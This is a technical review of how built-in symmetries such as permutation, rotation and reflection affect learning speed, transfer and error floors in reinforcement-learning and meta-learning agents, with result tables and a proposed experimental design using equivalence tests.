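In the first experiment, both learners trained separately on each of five kinds of two-armed bandit and were then tested on all five. Neither arm was better on average, so there was no bias to memorise and no reason to expect symmetry to help. Performance was measured by regret, the expected reward lost by not always pulling the better arm. Kirsch's doctoral thesis, *Automating AI Research* (2025), gives the difference in regret between the learners for all 25 combinations of training and test bandits. It ranged from 0.86 in SymLA's favour to 0.63 in MetaRNN's. The average was 0.16 in SymLA's favour, which is small compared with MetaRNN's average regret of about 1.9, so the two performed about equally well.

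The second experiment changed the number of arms, which MetaRNN's fixed output layer does not allow. The table gives SymLA's regret over 100 pulls. The last row shows the calculated regret from pulling arms at random, with each arm's payout probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, as in the experiment.

| Arms in training | Test: 2 arms | 8 arms | 10 arms | 12 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
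| 8 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| 10 | 14 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| 12 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| Random pulling | 17 | 39 | 41 | 42 |

SymLA moves easily between 8, 10 and 12 arms. It does badly after training on two arms, and Kirsch and colleagues suggest this is because two arms allow a more specialised solution. A learner trained on 12 arms also does slightly worse than random pulling when tested on two. This comparison is rough, because a learner can lose at most 100 points in 100 pulls, so the largest reported losses cannot be on the stated scale. A SymLA learner can run with any number of arms, but the symmetry does not guarantee that it will do well with a new number.

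#### Shuffled controls and swapped rewards

The next experiment used CartPole, Acrobot and MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Both learners trained on one of these tasks with its observations and actions in the usual order, and did about equally well over 500 steps. When the order was shuffled, SymLA's performance did not drop, while MetaRNN failed. As with rotated mazes, SymLA's result on the shuffled task follows from the proof. Its score on the original task was harder to predict, because SymLA had to work out what each input meant in every lifetime, while MetaRNN could have memorised it.

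In a small grid world, the agent earned 1 point for collecting a heart and lost 1 for stepping on a trap. MetaRNN went straight for the hearts from the start of each lifetime. SymLA started near zero and improved as it learned which object was good, but it still earned less than MetaRNN. Kirsch and colleagues expect that a truly general learning algorithm would catch up with enough practice, but 500 steps were too few to show this. When they swapped the two rewards, MetaRNN kept collecting what was now the wrong object, and its reward turned negative. SymLA learned the new rewards as it had learned the old ones.

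Swapping the rewards is equivalent to swapping the image channels that show hearts and traps, so the new task is in the same orbit as the old one. If the new task had instead made both objects worth avoiding, or rewarded the agent for reaching the heart only after it had visited the trap, no reordering would have turned the old task into the new one.

SymLA's slow start in the grid world may come partly from having too much symmetry. Its layer treats the image as an unordered list of numbers, so it would learn equally well if the pixels were shuffled. The designer knows which pixels are neighbours, but SymLA has to learn what each pixel means again in every lifetime. In CartPole, it has only a few inputs to identify.

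#### From a grid world to CartPole

Only the last experiment clearly went beyond reorderings. SymLA was trained on a grid world that rewarded moving towards a target, then tested on CartPole. The grid world's observations are zeros and ones, while CartPole's vary continuously, so Kirsch and colleagues passed each lifetime's grid-world observations through a random linear map. SymLA learned to do better than random play in CartPole, but MetaRNN didn't.

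This is the best evidence that a symmetric learning rule can help with a different kind of task, but it comes from one pair of environments. It is also unclear how much SymLA would have learned without the random maps. Kirsch writes in his thesis that the generalisation is "still quite limited" and calls for larger networks and more varied training.

### Shuffled senses without a reward signal

A learner can sometimes work out what its inputs mean without rewards. Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, sent each input to its own copy of one small network. Each copy receives only its own input and the agent's previous action, and outputs a message. An attention layer combines the messages using a fixed set of queries, so shuffling the inputs changes only the order in which the messages are summed. A copy can identify its input from how it changes over time and how it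 responds to the agent's actions. In a legged robot, for instance, many joint sensors produce similar numbers but respond to different motors.

The table gives average scores for swinging up a pole on a cart and for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot.

| Task | Ordinary, usual order | Ordinary, shuffled | Invariant, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 593 | 38 | 471 |
| Ant | 2,700 | 232 | 2,576 |

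The invariant agent keeps its score when the inputs are shuffled, but it scores 20% less than the ordinary agent on the original cart-pole task and 5% less on Ant. In a car-racing game, it scored 801, while a similar agent without the invariant layer scored 901. Tang and Ha attribute these lower scores to the time the agent needs at the start of each episode to identify its inputs.

Another of their tests fits this explanation. Reshuffling the inputs every 100 steps, which forces the agent to identify them again, cut its cart-pole score from 472 to 242 and its Pong score from a perfect 21 to −10. In Ant, the agent kept 93% of its score, so the effect of reshuffling depends heavily on the task.

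The invariant layer also helped with some changes that are not reorderings. Adding five channels of noise to the five cart-pole inputs only lowered the score to 461. In the racing game, Tang and Ha replaced the grass with four pictures. The invariant agent scored between 171 and 661, while the similar agent without the layer scored below zero on all four. Another method, which randomises the agent's visual input during training, did better on one picture, about the same on another and worse on two.

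However, the agent cannot handle shuffled actions. Tang and Ha explain that it would need feedback from the environment, including rewards, to learn what each action does. The agent also cannot detect swapped rewards, because its policy does not take rewards as input.

### Random relabelling in place of built-in symmetry

Randomness in the training data can also stop a learner from attaching a fixed meaning to each input. In *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary transformer on records of PPO agents as they improved, to predict each action from the earlier observations, actions and rewards. On a new task, the transformer's weights stay fixed and it learns from the growing record of its own attempts (in-context learning). To speed up this learning, they skipped some of the PPO updates in the training records, so that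 the transformer had to predict the actions of a better policy than the one it had just seen.

They also used many different random linear maps to mix the observations into 64 numbers and the actions into 16. Reordering is one kind of linear map, so these maps cover more kinds of changes than SymLA's symmetry does, but the method doesn't guarantee exact symmetry under any of them. The maps also give tasks with different numbers of sensors and motors the same format.

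Kirsch's thesis reports that a transformer trained without the random maps on Ant running in one direction could not learn to run in the other. With the maps, a transformer trained only on Ant also improved with practice on Reacher (a simulated arm), the two-legged HalfCheetah and a cart-pole task. It tended to learn faster than PPO at first but levelled off at a much lower return. The researchers label the work "Early results" in their slides.

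The variety of training tasks matters a great deal for this method. In related experiments on image classification, Kirsch found that transformers trained on few tasks memorised them, and that transformers learned unfamiliar tasks from examples only after training on many more.

In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2023) build on Algorithm Distillation, an earlier method that also trains a transformer on the records of learning agents. Algorithm Distillation did badly when the actions were reordered, and training it on data with permuted actions did not help. Their version, Headless-AD, gives every action a new random code at each training step. The transformer receives a list of the codes and outputs a code of its own, and the agent favours the action whose code is most similar to that output. Because the codes keep changing, the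 transformer has to learn from the record what each action does. It still receives the codes in some order, so its symmetry under relabelling may not be exact.

The bandit experiment is much like the memorisation example. In 95% of the training bandits, the odd-numbered arms were the good ones. Headless-AD still performed nearly as well as Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, when the good arms were even-numbered. It also worked well with up to 50 arms after training on 4 to 20.

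Headless-AD then had to find a hidden goal in a grid world where each action was a sequence of three moves. It trained on 50 of the 125 possible actions. Its success rate held up when those actions were permuted, when it could use only the other 75, and when it could use all 125. On the two larger sets, it did better than versions of Algorithm Distillation that had trained on those actions. This test went further than reordering familiar actions because 75 were new, but the new actions were still built from the same five basic moves and used in the same kind of room.

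Later work has tried to cover more varied tasks. *Vintix II* (2026) reports that an earlier model, trained on data from many domains, learned well in context on its training tasks but had limited success on unseen ones. It scales up a related method and changes how the model generates continuous actions, and reports substantially better results on unseen tasks. These gains come from broader training and a more flexible output, not from built-in permutation symmetry.

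### Discovered rules that keep backpropagation

Another option is to keep backpropagation, with the symmetries it already has, and learn only the objective that it optimises. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues found such a rule using only toy environments, and agents trained with it reached a non-trivial level of play on Atari games. According to Kirsch and colleagues, this rule receives the probability of the action taken but not the action's label, so it treats all actions alike.

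Oh et al. (2025) scaled up the approach with DiscoRL. Each agent outputs a policy and some extra predictions that have no predefined meaning. A meta-network takes these outputs and the rewards as input and sets the agent's objective. Many agents learn in parallel, and the outer loop adjusts the meta-network so that they earn more reward. The meta-network can then train new agents from scratch.

The first version, Disco57, was trained on 57 Atari games and tested on Procgen and on DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. Disco103 was also trained on Procgen and DMLab-30, and was tested on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. DeepMind reports strong results on unseen environments with very different observations and actions. The rule can be used with any number of actions, which suggests that it doesn't store separate instructions for each one, but this alone doesn't prove that relabelling the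 actions has no effect.

Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, compared Disco103 with DQN, a standard deep Q-learning algorithm, and with GREMLIN, a new rule discovered on 16 environments made from random neural networks. The agents were small and trained for 4 million steps. The table gives average returns over five agents.

| Task | Disco103 | GREMLIN | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −227 | −82 |
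| LunarLander | 94 | 47 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 178 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 282 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 189 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN in two Atari games. Both were in the set used to discover it, but here the agents received the console's memory instead of images. On the two tasks outside that set, Acrobot and LunarLander, it did worse than DQN. Its designers developed it with much larger agents that learned from images, so this test may understate how well it can perform. On all six tasks, GREMLIN trained agents better than its untrained version did, but not as well as DQN did. Its single discovery run was far smaller than Disco103's.

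DQN also uses backpropagation, so with an ordinary dense network it learns equally well when its inputs are reordered. Permutation symmetry therefore gives a learned rule a property that hand-written algorithms already have. It removes a weakness of black-box learners, but it doesn't make a rule learn quickly or reach a high score.

#### When the task changes midway

The symmetry of backpropagation also depends on the initial weights all coming from the same distribution. After training, the weights no longer look as if they do. If the inputs are reordered at this point, the agent has to undo what it has learned, and the proof does not cover how long this will take.

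*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) tested such changes on small games. When the observations were reversed partway through learning, agents trained by Disco103 recovered to a normalised score of 0.99. Those trained by A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, reached only 0.33, even though A2C also uses backpropagation. When the sign of the reward was reversed instead, both kinds of agent recovered almost fully.

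Disco103 also seemed to recover much faster than DQN when the actions were reversed in Catch, a game about catching a falling object, but DQN was learning from a larger store of old experience, much of which the reversal had made misleading. In that comparison, Disco103's average score after the switch was 0.52 higher. When Luo gave both algorithms stores of the same size, DQN's average was 0.09 higher, and when the stores were emptied at the switch, it was 0.32 higher.

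Disco103 has also learned to handle a symmetry that was not built into it. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can disrupt a learning algorithm designed for rewards of a certain size. In Catch, Disco103 kept a normalised score of at least 0.8 when rewards were anywhere from a thousandth to a thousand times their usual size. This depended partly on the meta-network's memory, which lasts through an agent's training. When Luo repeatedly reset that memory to zero, the rule no longer handled rewards below their usual size. In a longer version of the game, even with the memory intact, the largest reward scale the rule could handle was only a thousand times the smallest, so this learned invariance has limits that an exact one would not have.

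## Does built-in symmetry leave performance on the training task unchanged?

In most experiments, an agent with built-in symmetry also learns its training task faster than an agent without it. The two reach the same final return only when the agent without it has enough training time and network capacity to reach the best return.

### One pair of agents, three measures

Suppose the best possible return is 1 and an agent's return after n training steps is 1 − e^(−n/τ), where a smaller τ means faster learning. Let τ be 1 million steps for the plain agent and 250,000 for the one with built-in symmetry.

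| Measure | Plain agent | Symmetric agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final return, after 5 million steps | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Return after 500,000 steps | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Steps to reach a return of 0.9 | 2.3 million | 0.58 million |

Symmetry appears to have made no difference to training in the first row, but to have more than doubled the return in the second.

A correct symmetry doesn't change the best achievable performance on the training task, because at least one optimal policy is equivariant. It should speed up learning, because each experience also teaches the agent about transformed copies of that experience. An agent without the symmetry catches up unless training ends too soon, its network is too small to learn every orientation separately, or it never finds the reward. Sometimes symmetry gives no advantage in training. Hongbo Wang's symmetric world models fitted data from their training orientations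 no better than a larger ordinary model did, and SymLA scored about the same as an ordinary meta-learner on its training tasks.

Transfer can improve without a change in training return only when the agent trains on a limited set of levels. If a generator produces a new level for every episode, the training return is already a return on unseen levels, so Δ_train and Δ_test measure nearly the same thing. Cioba and colleagues tested this case in Frozen Lake, a game in which the agent crosses a small grid without falling into holes. Each of 2,000 episodes had a new random layout. Over 20 seeds, the symmetric learner lost less return during training and also scored higher on 40 test layouts.

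### How many episodes can a symmetry save?

For small problems, theory gives the expected speed-up. Dann and Brunskill (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, count the episodes in which an agent's policy falls more than ε short of the best return. They describe an algorithm that keeps separate statistics for every state and action. Leaving out constants and most logarithms, it has at most about

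H² C |S| |A| / ε² × ln(1/δ)

such episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here H is the length of an episode, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and C is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to. They also prove a lower bound for the hardest problems of a given size, which has the same form without C.

Mazouz and colleagues apply both bounds to the reduced problem, in which each orbit of states becomes one state. They prove that this divides the upper bound by the product of the orbit sizes of the states, actions and successor states, and the lower bound by the product of the first two. In their example, each orbit size is 2 and C|S||A| falls from 64 to 8.

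In general, this product overstates the saving. The agent has to learn about pairs of states and actions, and a group of |G| transformations can turn one pair into at most |G| different pairs, so merging the copies can't divide the number of pairs by more than |G|. In the small maze with its four orientations, merging reduces 112 pairs to 28. The states and moves there both have orbits of four, so multiplying the two would give a factor of 16 and leave seven pairs. Each of the seven merged states would then have only one move, leaving the agent no choice to make.

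Two actions can merge within a single state only if the state is itself symmetric, as with the upright pole. Such a state has a correspondingly smaller orbit, so the total factor still can't exceed |G|. The successor factor gives a further reduction only if one action can lead at random to several copies of the same state. In a deterministic maze, C is already 1 and can't shrink. For a ring whose rotations leave the actions unchanged, Mazouz and colleagues' corollary contains only the factor |G|.

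Cioba and colleagues count orbits of pairs, and they note that simpler dynamics cannot in general be defined on separate orbits of states and actions. Their bound concerns regret, the total return an agent loses over T episodes compared with an optimal one. They modify tabular Q-learning so that each experience updates every pair in its orbit. The regret bound is then proportional to

√(M × T),

where M is the number of orbits of pairs. If four rotations cut M to a quarter, the bound on regret halves after any given number of episodes. The average loss per episode falls to a chosen level in a quarter of the episodes, which agrees with a saving of |G|.

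Their main analysis covers kernel methods, which predict the value of a new state and action from recorded ones, giving more weight to those that a similarity function k rates as close. To build in the symmetry, they average the similarity over the group:

k_G(z, z′) = (1/|G|) Σ_g k(gz, z′),

where z and z′ are state-action pairs. The regret bound then falls by the full factor |G| instead of its square root. However, it is a looser bound to start with. In the tabular case it grows with |S||A|, while the one for Q-learning grows with the square root of that number. For a common family of kernels and inputs with many dimensions, the bound grows faster than the number of episodes unless the kernel is very smooth. Actual regret can't do that, so there the bound is no real limit.

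For continuous states, Mazouz and colleagues replace the number of states with a covering number, the number of balls of a given radius needed to cover the space. If it takes 100 balls to cover the dimension that a full circle of rotations removes, the symmetry saves a factor of about 100. Halving the radius to get a more accurate policy doubles the saving. Their theorem divides the coverings of states and actions separately, so it needs the same correction as the discrete version.

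### Rings, cubes and robot arms

Mazouz and colleagues' first experiment uses a ring of N cells. One cell is the goal and gives 10 points, each of the other cells has a 70% chance of holding a mine that subtracts a point, and the agent moves one or two cells in either direction. Both agents are the same deep Q-network, trained with the same settings. The symmetry comes from the environment, which rotates the ring at the start of each episode so that the goal is always in cell 0. The table gives the average number of steps to convergence over ten seeds.

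| Cells in the ring (= \|G\|) | Without symmetry | With symmetry | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 280.5 | 290.1 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 484.5 | 405.1 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 788.6 | 493.1 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1,444 | 617 | 2.3 |
| 25 | 1,966 | 829 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 3,016 | 997 | 3.0 |
| 35 | 6,207 | 1,351 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 177,334 | 2,157 | 82 |

On the smallest ring, the difference is well within the variation between seeds. Symmetry saves more steps as the ring grows, as the theory predicts, but not by the predicted amounts. The theoretical bound shrinks by a factor of N, while the measured saving is a factor of 4.6 at 35 cells and twice the size of the group at 40. From 35 to 40 cells, the ring grows by a seventh, but the plain agent needs 29 times as many steps. Redundant copies can't explain such a jump. More likely, the plain agent reached a limit of its network or its training settings. The paper's appendix describes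 only single-seed runs on rings of up to 30 cells, so the conditions behind the 40-cell result are not entirely clear.

The bounds also don't account for most of what these agents learn. With 40 cells there are 2³⁹ possible arrangements of mines, about 550 billion, and rotation reduces the number of states only by a factor of 40. Both agents converged after seeing a tiny fraction of these arrangements, so both must have generalised across arrangements that are not rotations of each other. Putting the goal in cell 0 also means the agent doesn't have to find it. A different standard pose, such as one that put the longest run of mines first, would remove the same symmetry and might help less.

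In a three-dimensional version with 125 cells and 64 possible moves, the final reward after 50,000 episodes was 17.0 with symmetry and −67.4 without it. Since an episode lasts at most 100 steps and 70% of the cells are mines, an agent that wandered for the whole episode would score about −67.4. The final rewards differ, but the agent without symmetry had hardly begun to learn.

The Rubik's cube experiment compares two ways of using the cube's 24 rotations. One turns each scrambled cube to a standard pose, and the other uses an equivariant network like that of van der Pol and colleagues. In both cases, the learned value estimate guides a search for a solution. The table gives the percentage of cubes solved, over ten seeds.

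| Cube | Plain | Standard pose | Equivariant network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 3×3 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| 4×4 | 61.7 | 97.0 | 95.0 |
| 5×5 | 42.7 | 83.7 | 81.0 |

The test scrambles come from the same generator as the training scrambles, so they measure performance on the training task. Δ_train is zero where the plain agent solves every test scramble, and 38 percentage points for the equivariant network on the 5×5 cube.

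The larger cubes are no harder to solve than the 3×3 cube, though, because the agents can turn only the outer faces. On a 5×5 cube, the three pieces between two corners therefore always move together, and the inner block of each face spins in place. The puzzle has exactly the positions and moves of a 3×3 cube, shown with more stickers. Its symmetry group is also the same size, so counting orbits predicts the same saving for both. Only the network's input grows, from 324 numbers to 900. The equivariant agents apparently handled a larger description of the same problem better, which is useful but different from the saving in the theorem.

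Mazouz and colleagues also trained simulated robot arms to stack three blocks and to assemble a nut. The symmetric agent earned more reward throughout training on both tasks. These agents started from a policy already trained by imitation, and observations and actions were expressed relative to the robot's pose during that stage too. Part of the lead may therefore have arisen before reinforcement learning began.

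### Robots that start at one angle or at any angle

Wang and colleagues had already found large training gains in robot experiments in 2022. A simulated arm had to pull one block against another, pick up an object or open a drawer, and it received a reward only when it succeeded. The objects started at random angles, so training covered the full range of rotations.

With Q-learning and 90-degree rotations, the symmetric agent learned faster and settled at a higher return than the plain agent on all three tasks, despite having fewer weights (2.6 million against 3.9 million). Further experiments used 45-degree rotations and soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions that learns from stored past experience. None of the agents without built-in symmetry learned to pick up objects or open drawers. On the three hardest tasks, which needed demonstrations to guide exploration, again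 only the symmetric agent succeeded. Networks with eight rotations generally did better than those with four, which did better than those with two.

Plain agents that never solve a task have not saturated, so these results don't contradict the theory that both kinds of agent reach the same ceiling given enough time. They do show that this condition can be hard to meet, because when rewards are rare, an agent that learns too slowly may never find enough of them to improve.

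Two smaller tests come closest to supporting the claim. In both, the objects always started at the same angle during training. Symmetry brought a smaller gain than before when the test also used that angle, but only the symmetric agent succeeded when the test used random angles. This is the hoped-for combination of a small Δ_train and a large Δ_test. However, the evidence consists of learning curves from four runs, and the smaller gain may not be zero.

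Wang and colleagues also found a way that a correct symmetry could accidentally lower the training return. Suppose the critic's last layer receives four numbers describing the scene and four describing the action, one for each orientation. If this layer is linear and its output must be invariant, it can only add up each list and combine the two sums. Rotating the action but not the scene doesn't change either sum, so the critic would give the same value to a push towards the block and a push away from it. Wang and colleagues avoided this by taking the largest value over the orientations instead of a sum.

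### Equal returns in fewer steps

*Reflex*, by Zhen and colleagues, reports both final return and steps to a threshold, which helps show how the two measures can lead to different conclusions. It covers six simulated control tasks with mirror symmetry, including balancing poles and walking on two or four legs. Because the symmetry comes from a training penalty, the results are only indirect evidence about built-in symmetry.

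Adding the symmetry term to SAC barely changed the final return on two tasks where SAC was already close to the maximum score. The return was 995.6 without the term and 996.7 with it in cart-pole, and 9,343 and 9,347 in a double pendulum. However, the symmetric agent reached SAC's final score in fewer steps. In cart-pole it took 37% of the training budget, compared with 65% for SAC itself, and in the double pendulum it took 36%, compared with 40%.

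On tasks with room for improvement, the final return also rose. PPO gained between 5% and 35% on the six tasks. Across both algorithms, the symmetric agent needed between 11% and 63% of the budget to match the plain agent's final score.

These comparisons are weakened by differences in training settings. The symmetric version of SAC used a higher learning rate and larger batches than standard SAC, and updated its target network less often. Zhen and colleagues also ran standard SAC with these settings, and it was unstable, but settings that suit the symmetric version are not a fair test of the standard one. Large variation between seeds also weakens the comparisons. On the four-legged robot, PPO averaged 2,809 without the symmetry term and 3,729 with it. If the reported spreads of 1,017 and 666 are standard deviations over the five seeds, a 95% interval for the difference runs from about −370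 to 2,210.

### A test that would isolate the claim

A decisive experiment needs a training set that the plain agent can master without learning the game in general. A set of only 100 CoinRun levels is one example. For rotations, 200 mazes that all face the same way might work. Both agents should train until their returns stop rising, and the researchers should report all three measures.

The symmetric and plain agents should also have the same number of weights. Because a symmetric network often does more computation per weight, a second plain agent should match it in computation instead. Each agent needs its own tuning, with the same number of trials, because tuning can change which method scores higher. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, lowering one PPO setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three methods on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81,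 enough to overtake another method.

If the symmetric agent finishes with a higher training return, its better test score may only mean it plays better on all levels. Researchers can then compare saved versions of the two agents that have the same training return, for example the symmetric agent after 1 million steps and the plain one after 3 million. Any remaining difference on the test levels can't come from a higher training return.

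#### Showing that two returns are equal

A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that Δ_train is zero. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) has an example from language-model training. Three seeds gave differences of 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, and the 95% interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069, which includes both zero and a gain three times the average.

In an equivalence test, researchers must show that the difference between two returns is smaller than a margin δ, chosen in advance as the largest difference they are willing to ignore. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a version in which the returns count as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −δ and δ. With a margin of 0.03, an interval from −0.10 to 0.12 fails even though the difference is not significant, while an interval from 0.002 to 0.018 passes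 despite a significant difference.

The equivalence margin has to be chosen before the results are known, because it can determine whether performance counts as unchanged. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, five of ten pairs of language models were equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten were at 0.03. Mondal and colleagues' Pacman agents, with training scores of 129 and 125, would fail an equivalence test with a margin of five points. If each score has a 95% interval of ±5, the widest they report, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to 2, which extends beyond the margin.

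#### How many seeds?

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to calculate how many training runs are needed to detect a difference between two algorithms. *What Broke & Why* (2026) does the same kind of calculation for language models trained by reinforcement learning, where the standard deviation of scores between seeds was about 5 percentage points. With that much variation, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 16 seeds for each method, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes about 99.

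Proving equivalence takes slightly more. If the true difference is zero and the researchers want an 80% chance of passing the test, each agent needs about

n = 17 × (σ/δ)²

seeds, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With σ at 5 points, that makes 18 seeds for a margin of 5 points, 48 for 3 points and 108 for 2. The experiments with robots and control tasks described above used four or five. In *CRAX*, the 95% interval around the final score was typically ±22% of the mean with five seeds, and on the hardest tasks it was still about ±30% with 20.

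Researchers can give both agents the same levels and starting states, then analyse the differences within each pair. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends such paired comparisons for reaching sound conclusions with fewer runs. Testing one trained agent on thousands of levels gives a precise score for that agent but doesn't show how the next training run would turn out, so it can't replace more runs. According to *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026), machine-learning papers that use equivalence tests have applied them to individual items or annotations, without modelling the variation between runs.

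#### Which test levels?

The experiment needs at least two test sets. The first should contain transformed copies of the training levels, with each orbit weighted as in training. The second should contain new levels that don't match any training level when all levels are turned to a standard pose. A single average over both sets would hide the difference between performance on transformed training levels and performance on new ones.

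The equal-return proof already determines the symmetric agent's score on the copies, so the result there mostly shows how badly the plain agent fails. The proof doesn't determine the symmetric agent's score on the second set. If it also scores higher than the plain agent there, and its training return is within the margin, it has learned something about mazes in general that the plain agent missed. If it scores higher only on the copies, the prior has given only the benefit that the proof guarantees.

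## When does a built-in symmetry do harm?

A built-in symmetry does harm when it makes an agent treat two situations as equivalent even though they need different actions. An ordinary agent that learns slowly can catch up with more training, but an agent with the wrong symmetry can't, because no setting of its weights will let it tell the two situations apart. Even a correct symmetry can leave an agent unable to choose between two equally good actions.

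### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic symmetry

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compares a network's symmetry with the function f it has to learn. For an input x that occurs in the task and a transformation g, there are three possibilities.

| Symmetry at x | Does gx occur? | Right output for gx |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | g f(x), as the network's rule requires |
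| Incorrect | Yes | Something else |
| Extrinsic | No | Undefined |

A built-in symmetry can be correct, incorrect and extrinsic for different inputs in a single task. For example, a network that reads digits might be required to give the same answer when the image is upside down. This rule is correct for 0, incorrect for 6, which becomes a 9, and extrinsic for 4, because nobody writes an upside-down 4.

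### The error floor

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction with a sign. It should go left at a 6 and right at a 9, and 70% of the signs are 6s. Its policy is invariant under half turns of the image, so it must go left with the same probability q at both signs. Its chance of choosing correctly is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is at most 0.7, when q = 1. The robot gets at least 30% of its decisions wrong, however long it trains. An ordinary network could get them all right, so if a correct turn earns 1 point, Δ_train is −0.3 at best.

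In general, an invariant classifier must give every input in an orbit the same label, so its best choice is the most probable label in that orbit. The rest of the orbit's probability is unavoidable error, and the sum over all orbits is the classifier's lowest possible error rate. A network that predicts a number should predict the average target value over the orbit, and its lowest possible mean squared error there is the variance around that average. If the 6 is worth 10 points and the 9 is worth 2, the best shared estimate is 7.6, with a mean squared error of 13.4.

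Wang and colleagues tested the error floor on printed digits with a network whose output is unchanged by all eight rotations and reflections of a square. The network must give a 6 and an upside-down 9 the same answer if the images are identical, so it should get half of the 6s and 9s wrong. These make up a fifth of the digits, which should limit accuracy to 90%. The network reached 92.5%, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary one. The floor holds only when the inputs the network must treat as the same match exactly, and the network probably beat the limit because in some fonts an upside-down 9 differs slightly from a 6.

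They also trained a simulated robot arm by imitation on a mixture of two jobs. The first, stacking a triangle on a cube, works equally well in mirror image, but the second, sorting, does not, because the red cube must always go left and the yellow triangle right. A mirror-equivariant policy can sort correctly only half the time, so if a fraction c of the jobs are stacking, its success rate is at most 0.5 + 0.5c. The measured rates were close to this bound, while an ordinary network did about equally well on every mixture.

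Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) give an example from reinforcement learning in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*. At every step, they randomly reflected the robot's camera image without moving the robot or the objects. The correct movement therefore stayed the same, but the equivariant agent had to reflect its movement whenever the image was reflected. The equivariant agent barely learned, while the ordinary agent still found a useful policy.

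These definitions assume that training and testing use the same inputs, but a transfer test changes the inputs. Suppose the delivery robot trains only on 6s. The half turn is then extrinsic, and the robot scores 1 in training. If the test has only 9s, the symmetry becomes incorrect and the robot scores 0. An ordinary robot would also score 1 in training, and would average 0.5 in the test if it guessed at the unfamiliar sign, so Δ_train is 0 and Δ_test is −0.5. Good training results therefore can't confirm that a symmetry is correct on transformed tasks that training leaves out.

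### Two equivalent exits

A correct symmetry causes a different problem when a state is its own mirror image, like the upright pole in cart-pole. Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a symmetrical room with one exit on the left and one on the right. Reflection g leaves the state s unchanged, so a deterministic equivariant policy must satisfy

π(s) = π(gs) = g π(s).

The chosen action must therefore be its own reflection, which rules out "left" and "right" but allows "stand still". If the action is a sideways velocity a, then a = −a, so the velocity must be zero. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (Xie and Smidt, 2024) states the general principle that an equivariant network cannot produce a less symmetric output from a more symmetric input.

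Randomising between left and right solves this, as it did for the pole. After the first step the agent is nearer to one exit, so the state is no longer symmetric and the agent can carry on. But many continuous policies output an average action and add random noise to it during training. If the evaluator removes the noise, the agent takes the average action, which is zero here, and never leaves.

Memory is useful when the agent can't see that it has moved. Suppose each exit is three steps away in thick fog. An agent that picks a direction at random at each step takes 3² = 9 steps on average, while one that remembers its first choice takes three. Memory isn't enough by itself, because if it starts out symmetric and every update is deterministic and equivariant, it stays symmetric as long as the observations do.

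A third remedy is to give the network an extra input that breaks the tie. Xie and Smidt construct sets of such inputs to suit the symmetries of the input and the desired output. In the room, the set could consist of an arrow pointing left and an arrow pointing right. The network f stays equivariant when the room x and the arrow b transform together:

f(gx, gb) = g f(x, b).

If it goes left when given the left arrow, it must go right when given the right arrow, and either choice gets the agent out.

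All three remedies assume that the exits are equivalent. If the left exit is always locked and the agent can't see the lock, the symmetry is incorrect, and an equivariant agent will start with the locked exit half the time.

Breaking a correct symmetry can also help a small network. *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* (2026) explains when limited capacity forces a model to treat equivalent inputs differently. For example, suppose a linear layer must summarise a position on a square floor, measured from the floor's centre, in a single number. An ordinary layer can keep the east-west coordinate and drop the north-south one. A layer that is equivariant under quarter turns can't favour either direction and can only output zero.

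### A symmetry hidden by the camera

When a robot's camera views a table from an angle, rotating the objects on the table doesn't rotate the image. Rotating the image shows the table tipped on its side, which the camera never produces, so a network's built-in symmetry to image rotation is extrinsic.

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested whether an equivariant network still helps when the images break its symmetry. They trained simulated arms on five tasks, including picking up a block and opening a drawer, using an angled camera and some expert demonstrations. An agent equivariant under the eight rotations and reflections of the image outperformed every alternative, including ordinary convolutional networks with a similar number of weights. The equivariant agent also learned faster on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where patterned floors and starry backgrounds break the image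 symmetry.

The benefit depends on how closely rotating the image matches rotating the real scene. When the researchers lowered the camera from directly overhead to 15 degrees above the table, the equivariant agent's final performance fell, most sharply between 30 and 15 degrees. The ordinary agent's performance mostly stayed level, but it rose in block pulling and block pushing.

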